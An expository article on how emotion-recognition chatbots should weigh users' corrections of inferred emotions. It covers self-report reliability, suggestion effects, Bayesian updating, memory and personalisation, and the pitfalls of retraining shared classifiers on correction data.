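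Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, offers a more formal argument. Suppose 1,000 annotators label the invented message "I'm fine, it's just been a long week", and 550 choose sadness, 350 neutral and 100 anger. Inoshita defines the meaning of an expression as a distribution like this one. Some uncertainty about it comes from having too few annotators and disappears as more are added. The rest is real disagreement, which remains however many annotators take part. With the handful of annotators that datasets normally have, nobody can reliably estimate this disagreement for a single message, however confident the classifier is. Inoshita then adds an explicit moral premise, that a system which cannot recover a quantity must not be treated as the authority on it, and concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say, a norm called affective sovereignty.

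The statistical half of this argument is about perceived emotion, because the distribution consists of observers' labels. It gives a good reason not to let a classifier overrule the user, but even if observers can't determine what the user feels, it doesn't follow that the user can. To support that claim, Inoshita relies on the user's better access to the context, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. Inoshita takes the norm that the person remains the final arbiter, even when a system predicts their emotions well, from Kim, who named it and defends it on ethical grounds. Kim also argues that self-reports deserve prima facie authority because an outside label is an imperfect proxy for what somebody feels. However, giving users the final say doesn't show how often their answers are accurate.

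### Authors against observers

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of label. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who supplied 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

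Observers' labels agreed poorly with the authors' own. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The table gives averages across emotions. Precision is the share of an observer's labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the observer also chose.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 (0 to 1) |
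|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models beat the human annotators by finding more of the authors' emotions, not by being right more often when they named one. Being similar to the author helped annotators only slightly overall, but for grief and sadness, similar annotators matched or beat the models. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their results by a statistically significant amount, but too little to matter in practice.

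Observers had little trouble with posts that contained explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". The worst mismatches included posts with almost no emotional language. In one, the author introduced a pet dove by name and species and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other badly misread posts came from Reddit discussions whose context the observers couldn't see. Many authors also chose "neutral" for posts that contained clear emotional cues.

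The observers may not be responsible for the whole gap, because a low kappa doesn't show whose labels are wrong. Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions they believed the post expressed, which isn't quite the same as what they felt when writing it, and the posts could be up to a year old. Some of the authors' labels looked spurious, but the researchers kept them because no outsider can verify what an author felt. The results are strong evidence that observers' labels are a bad substitute for authors' labels, but weaker evidence that the authors' labels are correct.

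A user and a system can disagree without either being wrong, because the same word can refer to different things. The people interviewed for *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021) wore stress trackers. They used "stress" to mean a feeling of pressure, but the devices measured bodily arousal, which can rise after a meal. One user was baffled by his readings until the researchers explained that digestion puts a burden on the body. Similarly, a user who rejects the label "down" may be objecting only to the word.

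The body can also change without the person noticing. In *ElectroCalm* (2026), mild electrical stimulation of the neck altered participants' physiological stress during a memory task, but their reported stress didn't change. The task may have distracted them from bodily signals, or the effect may have been too faint to feel. They also rated their stress afterwards, whereas the sensors recorded it continuously. If the participants were unaware of the change, they were not wrong about how they felt. An agent designed to identify felt emotion should accept such a report, but one that monitors physical strain should use the sensor data.

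### Being told how one feels

Another problem is that a confirmation question may itself alter the user's answer. The best-known evidence comes from *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018), which began with a survey of 188 people about technology that automatically tracks personal data. Respondents chose up to three kinds of data from a list of 14 and gave their main reason for wanting each.

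People who hope a machine will reveal their feelings are in a weak position to correct it. Hollis (2018), in her dissertation *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, reports that many respondents wanted to track stress and emotion. Of those who chose emotion, 63% mainly wanted to understand themselves or see how the feeling related to other things, as did 42% of those who chose stress. Respondents who wanted to track calories or their use of time, by contrast, mostly hoped to improve or reach a goal. One respondent wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions", and many expected such a system to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

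The experiment that followed had 64 participants. The system measured electrodermal activity, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises as people sweat slightly when aroused. This signal can't distinguish pleasant excitement from unpleasant tension. Hollis and colleagues presented the same kind of data in three ways:

- in the positive frame, it showed that a person was "alert and engaged";
- in the negative frame, it showed that a person was "stressed";
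- in the control condition, it came with no interpretation.

The frame significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Participants described how they had tested the system, yet they still deferred to its feedback. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

A guess such as "It sounds as if this week has left you feeling down" also frames the user's answer. A user with a vague sense of discomfort may settle on "down" because the agent offered that word. The agent then records a "yes" as independent confirmation, even though its own wording partly prompted the answer.

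The effect may be smaller in conversation, because a skin sensor plausibly detects something its wearer can't, whereas a text chatbot has only what the user typed. "Alert" and "stressed" are also both reasonable descriptions of an aroused person, so most of the effect may have come from labels settling ambiguous feelings rather than overturning clear ones. Some participants did override their own judgement, though, which suggests that both happen.

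A small pilot study indicates that people can believe an emotion rating of their writing even when it is random. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. While they typed, a gauge called the E-meter appeared to rate how positive their writing was. It actually drifted slowly up or down at random, moving with each word of more than four letters. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

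Several participants had tested the gauge by adding positive words, and some were impressed. Others made excuses for its mistakes; one wrote "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the E-meter could see past their words to their real mood. One of these three noted that the writing alone should have produced a fairly neutral reading, but that the week had indeed been hard. The median means very little because there were only 12 participants, four of whom were the researchers' contacts and tried early versions. Springer and colleagues didn't test whether the gauge changed anyone's mood. Their study does show that people will find reasons to accept a reading that has no connection to what they wrote.

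Nobody appears to have repeated the Hollis experiment with a conversational agent, and related studies have mixed results. *In Sync* reports an experiment in which people did several short tasks, some while watching a display of their heart rate. The stress they reported matched their heart rate more closely when they could see the display. The display may have helped them notice their own arousal, or they may have copied the reading into their answers. A developer who adds confirmation questions faces the same ambiguity, because users may start agreeing with the classifier more often even if it hasn't become more accurate.

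Smartwatch users seem harder to sway. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) asked people about times when their watch's data didn't match how they felt. Fourteen participants ignored these mismatches because they trusted their feelings. One said, "I trust more my feeling, I don't trust the watch". Others doubted themselves, and some who had felt stressed calmed down when they saw a better reading. If they then reported feeling calm, the report would be accurate, but it would describe a state that the watch had helped to create.

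Changing the wording doesn't always make a difference. Hollis later told some users of a stress tracker and a mood tracker that the goal was to reduce stress or become more positive, and told others that it was to know themselves accurately. The groups' well-being didn't differ significantly. But everyone in the stress study believed that the device's vibrations indicated stress, so she was testing the effect of a stated goal rather than an emotion's name.

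The easiest precaution is to ask an open question before naming an emotion, so that the user first answers in their own words. A warning may also help. *Inform and do no harm* describes an experiment with 215 healthy people in which a workshop about ADHD raised the share who gave at least a middling rating to "I believe I have ADHD" from 28% to 58%. The rise was half as large when participants also learned how expectations can produce symptoms. This result may not apply to passing emotions, since the study was about a diagnosis, but an agent can easily add "this is only a guess, and you'd know better".

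### Denial, haste and letting it go

People also have motives for resisting a reading. Hollis reviews research on self-knowledge and distinguishes lacking information about oneself from wanting to protect a favourable self-image. She describes an experiment by Vazire in which people judged their own extraversion more accurately than their intelligence, where more was at stake for their pride. She also cites her own group's finding that users doubted an analysis more when it was negative about them. If emotions work the same way, users will dispute "sad" or "jealous" more readily than "happy", even when all three are equally accurate. Corrections would then be biased in one direction, and collecting more of them wouldn't remove the bias.

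Haste and distraction make self-reports worse in a different way. Hollis describes an experiment by Van Boven and Robinson in which people doing a demanding mental task relied more on gender stereotypes to recall how they had felt moments earlier. Someone answering an agent on a crowded train may do something similar and give the answer that usually fits, such as "tired" at the end of a week.

Other people try to answer carefully but can't find the right word. Psychologists call a marked and lasting difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings alexithymia, but milder versions are common. Feelings are also often mixed, as in Li and colleagues' example of frustration beneath gratitude. A person who is both tired and sad may say "No, just tired" because tiredness is easier to name. The developer then adds another error by recording the answer as neutral.

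Some users disagree with an inference but don't correct it. Springer and colleagues describe KnowMe, a program by Warshaw and colleagues that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its conclusions, but they hesitated to do so even when they disagreed or found the portrait unflattering. An agent that asks about feelings gives users another reason to agree, since saying "yes" usually lets them avoid a further question.

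People can even overlook changes that someone else makes to their own answers, an effect called choice blindness. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly moved participants' marks on a questionnaire scale by more than half its length on average. Participants left 39% of the altered answers uncorrected, and 72% of them missed at least one. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41% of these changes. But when the researchers revealed the trick and asked for the original ratings, participants gave the altered value in only 3% of trials. Most of those who let a wrong answer stand had not been persuaded by it, which is another reason not to count an unchanged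 label as confirmed.

Finally, a user's feeling may change before they answer the agent's question or correct it unprompted. A truthful report of the new feeling can then guide the next reply but mislabel the earlier message. Developers can reduce this error by having the agent ask promptly and about a definite moment ("when you wrote that"), although users may misremember how they felt.

### What a correction is worth

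All these errors mean that an agent should treat a correction as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the exact method. If $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for emotion $c$, and $P(a \mid c)$ is the probability that a person in that state would give answer $a$, the revised probability is

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{p_c \, P(a \mid c)}{\sum_k p_k \, P(a \mid k)}$$

In the invented exchange, the agent asks whether the week has left the user feeling down. The user answers "No, just tired", which the system records as neutral. Suppose 90% of people in a neutral state would answer this way, along with 30% of sad people and 30% of angry people.

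| | Sadness | Neutral | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the answer | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Probability of giving this answer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.165 | 0.315 | 0.030 |
| Probability after the answer | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

The last row is the product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.51.

Neutral is now much more probable than sadness, but the probability of sadness is still almost a third. Sadness was more probable at first, and a neutral person is only three times as likely as a sad one to give this answer. Setting the probability of sadness to zero would be correct only if sad people never said they were just tired. If only 3% of them did, with the other figures unchanged, the probability of sadness would fall to about 0.05.

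The remaining doubt makes the question less valuable. The rule for when to ask assumed that the user's answer is always right, so that a question removes all of the agent's 0.45 chance of error. With unreliable answers, the benefit is the improvement in the agent's best guess. If asking costs $A$ and a wrong reply costs $W$, the agent should ask when

$$\left(\sum_a \max_c \, p_c \, P(a \mid c) \; - \; \max_c \, p_c\right) \times W > A$$

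For simplicity, this example treats every answer other than "No, just tired" as a "yes". A sad or angry person then says "yes" with probability 0.70 and a neutral person with probability 0.10. The agent's best guess is neutral after a "no" and sadness after a "yes", so it is right with probability 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.70, compared with 0.55 if it doesn't ask. Asking removes a third of the errors, and is worthwhile only if a wrong reply is more than about 6.7 times as bad as having to ask. With perfectly reliable answers, the threshold was 2.2.

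Suggestion reduces the value further by making a "yes" less informative. If hearing the agent name sadness leads a third of the people who would have said "no" to say "yes", whatever they feel, sad people say "no" with probability 0.20 and neutral people with probability 0.60. A "no" is still three times as likely from a neutral person as from a sad one, so it is as informative as before. But a "yes" is now only twice as likely from a sad person as from a neutral one (0.80 against 0.40), down from seven times (0.70 against 0.10). The agent is now right 65% of the time, and a wrong reply has to do ten times as much harm as the question to justify asking. If people are as suggestible as Hollis and colleagues' experiment implies, developers should worry more about the confirmations they collect than about the corrections.

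Repeating the question doesn't help much either, because a person who hid their sadness the first time will probably hide it again for the same reason. If the agent treats the repeated answer as fresh evidence and applies the rule again, its estimate for sadness drops to 0.14, but this counts largely the same evidence twice. Asking a different question, or asking on a different day, gives the agent more evidence.

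All these percentages are invented. Measuring them would require knowing what people really felt, which researchers usually learn by asking them. A researcher could compare quick answers given to an agent with longer interviews or with anonymous reports later the same day, when users have less reason to hide anything. Even rough estimates would be better than the usual practice of treating every answer as certain, which assumes that the 0.30 for sad people is zero.

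### Accepting an answer and recording it

Continuing to doubt someone who has just explained how they feel can seem disrespectful, and people do resent a machine that claims to know better. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reports on an AI tool that rewrote people's words in a more positive light, which participants could find patronising. One said that such advice might be easier to take from another person, who wouldn't seem to be "acting like they know everything I'm going through". For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 social media users, who described emotions as intimate, complex and hard to define. Many found automatic emotion recognition invasive and feared losing control and being misrepresented.

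The objection is right about what the agent should say. After "No, just tired", it should drop the subject of sadness and ask about the week. Replying "I still think you might be sad" would be rude, and foolish because sadness is no longer the most likely state. It would also teach the user not to voice their next denial. Participants in Andalibi and Buss's study expected people to post less, or more vaguely, if they knew software was inferring their emotions.

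What the agent records can differ from how it replies to a correction. A friend who hears "just tired" can take the answer at face value, talk about something else, and still pay a little more attention next time, without being disrespectful. The agent can likewise choose a reply that suits a tired person and wouldn't hurt a sad one, while keeping the probability of sadness at 0.32. Inoshita's norm permits this because it forbids treating a system's output as the authoritative determination of someone's emotion, and a probability of 0.32 is not such a determination. Storing "user is sad" as a fact would violate the norm. Keeping the remaining probability matters more when a mistake would be more dangerous, most of all when a user denies suicidal thoughts.

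This separation is open to abuse. A system could agree with every correction in conversation but keep its classifier's estimate internally, which would make the correction worthless. Bayes' rule provides a partial safeguard, because if "yes" raises the probability of sadness, "no" has to lower it. In the example, "yes" raises it from 0.55 to 0.79 and "no" lowers it to 0.32, and the average of those results, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 0.55 again. A developer who counts "yes" as evidence of sadness, and also counts "no" as evidence because the user must be in denial, has broken this rule, and no user could prove such a system wrong.

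The other safeguard is to keep the user's answer and the system's estimate as separate entries. EmotionStream, a tool by Chandrasekaran et al. (2025) that helps people reflect on their emotions, combines users' self-reports with the output of emotion-recognition algorithms. In a conversational agent, one entry would contain the words "just tired" with the time and the question that prompted them, and the other would contain the revised probabilities. The user should be able to see both. If the system merges them into a single label, nobody can later tell whether "neutral" came from the user, the classifier, or a list of options that didn't include "tired".

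## Updating the emotion classifier from corrections

Once a system has stored the words "just tired" and its revised probabilities, it can keep the correction in the conversation or in a long-term memory. Its developer can also use the correction to adapt the emotion classifier to this one user, or add it to the data used to retrain the classifier for everybody. The more people an update reaches, the longer it takes and the more harm a wrong correction can do.

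| Update | Input | Method | Speed | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or memory | The user's words | The language model reads them along with the next message | The next reply | The agent loses the note, or applies it where it doesn't fit |
| Personalisation | One user's messages and labels | Further training, or a prompt tuned to that user | Minutes, once there are enough labels | Labels are scarce, and the classifier learns the user's habitual denials |
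| Shared model | Many users' messages and labels | Retraining, testing and release | Usually weeks or more | Skewed samples, forgetting, false labels, and errors that fall on minorities |

### Keeping the correction in the conversation

The quickest update is to leave the correction in the dialogue history. This affects no other users, and the user can reverse it by saying something different. Most corrections concern a passing mood, so this is often enough.

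A separate emotion classifier may still not receive the correction. If it reads only the latest message, and the user next writes "Yeah, it never ends", it may well return sadness again. The developer can prevent this by starting the next estimate from the revised probabilities and letting their influence fade over the following hours, since moods fade too.

The correction is lost when the conversation ends unless the agent has a long-term memory. This memory typically holds short notes that the agent adds to its prompt when they look relevant. A note such as "When this user mentions a long week, they are tired, not sad" turns an answer the user gave one evening into a rule, and it has the same drawback as a standing instruction written by the user.

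Assistants often apply such rules badly. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of how language models use stored preferences, and found that models widely apply them where they don't belong. Their method, which has the model check whether a stored preference is relevant to what the user wants now, fixed 80% of the bad cases observed in a large commercial assistant. The benchmark covers preferences in general and includes no corrections of emotions, but a note about long weeks could be misapplied in the same way if the user wrote the same sentence after a funeral.

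Stored information can also distort the agent's readings when the user hasn't corrected anything. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models emotional-intelligence tests whose correct answers don't depend on the user, and attached different user profiles to the same scenarios. The models' interpretations changed with the profile, and several of the strongest models were more accurate for socially advantaged profiles. A memory that records somebody's job and background may therefore change how the agent reads "I'm fine". Developers can reduce both problems by storing a correction as a dated event rather than a trait.

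### One training step

To change the classifier itself, a developer has to train it on the correction. With target probabilities $y_c$ in place of a single label, the cross-entropy penalty on the classifier's probabilities $p_c$ is

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \ln p_c$$

If the developer takes "No, just tired" as certain and records it as neutral, the target is 1 for neutral and 0 for the other categories. Training needs the gradient of this penalty, which is the rate at which it rises as each raw score $z_c$ rises. For a softmax classifier the gradient is simply the probability minus the target:

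$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

The developer can instead use as the target the probabilities that Bayes' rule gave after the user's answer.

| | Sadness | Neutral | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Target if the correction is certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | −0.65 | 0.10 |
| Target if the correction is only evidence | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
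| Gradient | 0.23 | −0.27 | 0.04 |

Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so both targets lower the score for sadness and raise the score for neutral. Suppose one step subtracts the whole gradient from the scores, which were 1.70, 1.25 and 0. The probability of sadness then falls from 0.55 to 0.29 with the certain target and to 0.44 with the uncertain one. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the model's parameters, which also determine the scores of every similar message.

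The uncertain target is safer mainly because of where training stops. The gradient reaches zero when the classifier's probabilities equal the target. With the uncertain target, this happens when sadness has a probability of 0.32, whereas the certain target keeps pushing sadness towards zero. A classifier that learns from thousands of certain "just tired" labels will end up almost ruling out sadness in anyone who writes that it's been a long week, including people who are hiding their sadness. The uncertain target's smaller step matters less, since a developer could get that by training more slowly.

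The uncertain target has weaknesses too. It depends on a guess about how often sad people claim to be tired. It also depends on the classifier's earlier probabilities, so the developer should calculate it only once. Recalculating it after the step above would lower the target for sadness from 0.32 to 0.23, although the user had said nothing new.

The classifier can't learn about tiredness from either target, because tiredness needs its own category. Adding one means adding an output and finding examples for it, without making the classifier worse at recognizing the existing categories. Geoffroy, Gerspacher and Prevost (2025), in *High Semantic Features for the Continual Learning of Complex Emotions*, taught a classifier to recognize basic emotions in faces and then, step by step, compound ones, reaching 75% accuracy. Describing each face by its muscle movements helped, since these remain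 meaningful when the categories change, while features extracted by neural networks often do not. The labels came from a dataset, not from users' corrections.

### Adapting the classifier to one user

People express emotions differently, and a classifier usually has no data on a new user. *MuMTAffect* (2025), which deals with bodily signals, notes that classifiers often do much worse on people who weren't in the training data, because people differ in their resting state and in how strongly they react. Labels from the new user should help, but *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) notes that they are often unavailable. A correction loop could supply these labels.

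*WISE*, a 2016 paper by Eskimez, Sturge-Apple and colleagues, gives an idea of how much a few labels can improve a classifier. It describes a website where users upload recorded speech and accept or change the emotion suggested for each passage. The program then retrains on their choices. For the test, the researchers simulated the users by supplying the known labels from a collection of acted speech, in which professional actors read neutral phrases such as dates and times. The test used 727 utterances from seven actors, covering six emotions.

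In each trial, the researchers trained the classifier on examples from six of the actors and tested it on the seventh. They then added 12 labelled utterances one at a time, two for each emotion. With four starting examples per emotion, accuracy began at about 37%, compared with about 17% for guessing. It rose to about 63% when the 12 new utterances came from the seventh actor, but only to about 41% when they came from the other six, so most of the improvement came from using the seventh actor's speech rather than from having more examples. Starting with the utterances that the classifier labelled with the least confidence worked slightly better, which is some support for asking users when confidence is low.

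Real corrections would probably help less than the simulated ones in WISE. Its classifier started out weak, so it had a lot to gain. Every simulated label was right, and the labels covered all six emotions evenly, while users' moods are much less evenly distributed. In the study by Dragut and colleagues, 16 of the 20 participants said they felt calm or attentive before they talked to the robot. A user like that could take months to supply two examples each of fear and disgust. WISE's users would also often be labelling other people's voices, so even a live trial might not have shown what happens when people correct readings of their own emotions.

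A more recent system also improved quickly at first, with diminishing returns after that. EmoGaze, described in *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026), infers emotions from tiny eye movements. Under the proposed design, a phone would occasionally ask users how they feel, and the system would give their answers extra weight when it retrains. The researchers tested this by giving the system different shares of a new user's labelled data instead of asking anyone. Using 1% of the data improved performance by 2.3%. Beyond 10% there was little further gain, and with 20% the system reached 84.2%. The researchers estimate that a user could provide enough labels in under a minute, but the test didn't measure whether users would respond to the phone's questions or how accurate their answers would be.

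Developers who rent a language model from another company usually can't retrain it, but they can tune the prompt. *Discrete Prompt Tuning via Recursive Utilization of Black-box Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to fit one person's labels, using only a few examples. The test data came from an existing dataset and consisted of 15 people's labels for the emotions that pictures aroused in them. Data on felt emotions is unusual and useful, but these people weren't correcting a machine.

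*I Know Your Feelings Before You Do* (Li, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) proposes a spoken dialogue system that would adapt without asking the user for anything. The system would predict how the user will feel after its next remark. When confidence in the prediction is low, an emotion recogniser would estimate the user's emotion from their actual reply, and the system would retrain the predictor on that estimate as if it were correct. The researchers had not built this system. To see whether prediction was feasible, they examined six conversations of about 15 minutes between students and a remotely operated android. In the one conversation they report in detail, the student's arousal correlated strongly with the robot's (0.78). The student's valence correlated moderately with the robot's in the main part of the conversation (0.54) but hardly at all during the greetings and goodbyes (0.09 and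 0.07).

The researchers call the retraining step "self-correction", but it can correct the predictor only where the recogniser is right. If the recogniser mistakes a user's flat voice for sadness, the predictor will learn to expect sadness, and the two will agree more and more. No user corrected an emotion in these conversations, though in one printed excerpt a student corrects the robot for mishearing the name of their home town.

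Learning from the user's own answers has a similar weakness. Suppose somebody says "just tired" whenever they're sad. A personalised classifier will learn to predict that answer and stop detecting the sadness. Its measured accuracy will rise even though it misses the sadness, because the test compares its output with the user's answers. Developers of personalised classifiers should therefore keep some of the general classifier's uncertainty, especially about dangerous states.

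### One person's labels or everybody's average

An older study, *Evaluating Evaluators*, found no benefit from learning one person's labels. Mower, Matarić and Narayanan used IEMOCAP recordings of five actresses and ratings by two listeners, who had each judged about 1,700 clips. They trained models on either one listener's ratings or the average of both to assign each clip one of three levels of valence and one of three levels of activation.

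| Trained on | Tested on | Valence, % correct | Activation, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | Listener 1 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Average | Listener 1 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| Listener 2 | Listener 2 | 44.3 | 55.8 |
| Average | Listener 2 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| Average | Average | 52.7 | 56.9 |

Mower and colleagues conclude that averaged ratings capture the sound of emotional speech better than one person's ratings do. Their evidence is that the model in the last row outperforms both individual models on each scale, but only two of those four differences were statistically significant. That model also predicts averaged ratings, which are easier to predict than a single person's because they contain less random error.

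An agent has to predict what one particular user feels, so the rows that test models on a listener's own ratings are more relevant. In those rows, models trained on that listener's ratings did not perform significantly differently from models trained on the average ratings. The study supports few further conclusions because it had only two listeners, both judging other people's acted emotions.

The result is also compatible with WISE, because the two studies personalised different things. WISE adapted to a new speaker's voice while keeping the meaning of the labels fixed, whereas Mower and colleagues adapted to a listener's way of rating the same voices. Voices seem to differ in stable ways that a classifier can learn, but much of the difference between two listeners' ratings may be noise.

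A simple model shows when each approach should win. Suppose that a user's true ratings differ from the group's average by a fixed amount $d$, and that each rating the user gives also contains random error with variance $\sigma^2$. An estimate based on $n$ of the user's ratings has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Using the group's average instead gives a squared error of $d^2$. The user's own ratings are therefore better when

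$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

If each label typically has a random error of one point on a five-point scale, a user who differs from the average by half a point must supply more than 4 labels before a personal model becomes more accurate than a general one. A user who differs by a fifth of a point must supply more than 25. A weighted mixture of the two models is more accurate than either, with the personal model given more weight as labels accumulate. Adapting a general classifier to a user does roughly this, and Mower and colleagues suggest adapting averaged models to individual users.

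People seem to differ more in the emotions they feel than in the emotions they perceive. In *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025), participants' agreement about short clips of speech was 77.7% on whether the emotion in a clip was positive or negative, but only 56.0% on how aroused the clip made them feel. Information about the clip's own emotion raised a model's F1 for predicting perceived valence from 0.34 to 0.77. For felt arousal, the participants' personality traits were what helped, raising F1 from 0.36 to 0.52. Averages across people should therefore work well for predicting what observers would say, but a user's own labels should matter more for predicting what that user feels. The participants reported their own feelings about the clips but didn't correct a machine's guesses.

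There's also good evidence that people differ in how they perceive emotions, and that a population average misses these differences. Chen, Alagapan and Pananjady (2026), in *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries*, showed people a face and a slider that changed its expression from neutral to happy or sad in 100 small steps. Participants stopped the slider where the expression first looked different, and their stopping points varied widely. When the researchers used each person's own stopping point to set up a comparison task, participants found its parts more equal in difficulty than when the researchers used a threshold estimated from the whole group. Participants didn't judge their own emotions, and the researchers didn't train an emotion classifier on the answers. But a similar slider is worth using for corrections, because one stopping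 point gives information about every position on the scale, far more than a bare "no" provides.

### Retraining the shared model

Retraining on pooled corrections changes the classifier for every user, so a developer should clean the corrections, mix them with older training data, and test the new classifier before releasing it. This takes time, but human labels seem worth collecting. *Foundation Model Assisted Automatic Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023) used language models to label extra training data from podcasts and sitcom dialogue. When the labels came only from agreement among several language models, the podcast data consistently made speech emotion recognition worse. With even limited human feedback on the labels, the extra data consistently improved it. The people giving feedback were judging other people's speech, not their own.

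Human feedback can be a choice between two outputs instead of a label. Fedorov and Korobchenko (2025), in *Human Feedback Driven Dynamic Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a model to follow a speaker's changing mixture of six emotions, so that a digital character's face could change with the voice. Labelling every moment of a recording is laborious, so they generated five emotional sequences for each of 400 clips from MELD and animated a face to match each one. Annotators watched two videos of the same clip and chose the better one. The researchers then trained the model on 1,500 of these choices with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones.

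The average error fell from 0.200 to 0.195, on a scale of 0 to 1 for each emotion. This improvement may not be real, because it is tiny, was measured on only 40 sequences, and is based on the best score each model reached during training. The annotators sometimes found it hard to choose between two sequences. Nobody corrected a reading of their own emotion, and a user in the middle of a conversation is unlikely to compare videos of an animated face.

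The experiment is more informative about how much a model should change in response to feedback. One setting controls how similar the new model stays to the old one.

| Strength of the tie to the old model | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.215 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.200 |

The feedback made no measurable difference when the tie was very strong. When the tie was very weak, the model ended up worse than before the feedback because it lost some of what it had learned earlier.

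A month of corrections from tired users could make a classifier better at recognising tiredness and worse at recognising anger, because hardly anyone corrected anger that month. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard defences are to mix old examples into the new training data or to penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. *Affect and Effect* (2026) studies the second approach in classifiers that learn from the brain signals of one person after another, and examines its limitations in theory and in experiments.

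To notice forgetting, developers have to measure it separately from improvement. *Robust Emotion Recognition via Bi-Level Self-Supervised Continual Learning* (2025), whose system keeps a buffer of 200 old samples, reports three figures: how well the model adapts to each new person, how well it generalises, and how much it forgets. For $S$ people in sequence, forgetting is

$$F = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}(a_j - m_j)$$

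where $a_j$ is the accuracy on person $j$ straight after training on that person, and $m_j$ is the accuracy on the same person after training on the next one. If accuracy on one user falls from 80% to 65% once the model has learned from somebody else, that user adds 15 points to the sum. A developer who reported only the accuracy on each newest user would never see this. Neither this study nor *Affect and Effect* involved users correcting an agent's readings. Keeping each user's adjustments separate from the shared model avoids this interference between users, though it also means that users can't benefit from each other's corrections.

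Even genuine self-reports can make a shared model worse if they come from the wrong setting. El-Tawil and colleagues took models trained on observers' labels of podcasts and trained them further on 2,411 self-reports from IEMOCAP, whose actors had rated recordings of themselves. They then tested the models on unscripted monologues from other speakers. The audio model's agreement with those speakers' own ratings of valence fell from 0.258 to 0.040. Two text models changed much less; one improved and one got worse. El-Tawil and colleagues think the acting was probably the cause. The actors were rating emotions they had performed, and they had no machine's guess to correct. A developer who pools corrections from a refund desk and a companion app should test the updated model in both settings.

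### Whose corrections enter the pool

Corrections alone are a poor training sample because they leave out the messages the classifier labeled correctly. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 messages "sad" and be right about 600. If the users who sent the other 400 all change the label to "neutral" and the rest leave it alone, the corrections will contain 400 "neutral" examples and no "sad" ones. A classifier trained only on these corrections will learn that such messages are never sad, although most of them are.

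Users rarely correct missed signs of distress. When an agent takes a despairing user to be fine, it usually shows no label and asks no question, so the user has nothing to correct. The corrections are therefore mostly of false alarms, and training on them makes the classifier detect sadness less often.

Some users also correct far more than others. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) had people check a model's estimates, from 0 to 100%, of how engaged someone in a video was. One group of 33 people saw the model's real estimates. Another group of 29 saw reversed estimates, so that 80% became 20%. In a separate condition, the same 29 people saw real estimates but were first told that the model had a history of poor performance.

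Participants mostly accepted the real estimates and corrected the reversed ones. After the warning they corrected real estimates more often, which suggests that some corrections reflect the system's reputation rather than the quality of its output. The warning may not be the only reason, since the tasks differed between conditions and participants had apparently already seen the model fail. Thirteen people changed labels after the warning, and 12 of them rated their own critical thinking highly. Participants aged 20 to 25 changed labels most and those over 30 less, but with so few people both patterns are only suggestive. It is unclear from the published description whether participants judged their own engagement or somebody else's. The researchers report no retraining on the corrections.

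The best remedy for a skewed sample is to ask some users at random, whatever the classifier's confidence, and to record explicit confirmations as well as corrections. The developer can also weight the answers. If a tenth of older users and half of younger users answer, each older user's answer should count ten times and each younger user's twice. But weighting doesn't help when the emotion itself affects who answers. If the most depressed users ignore the question, other users' answers can't stand in for theirs, however they are weighted.

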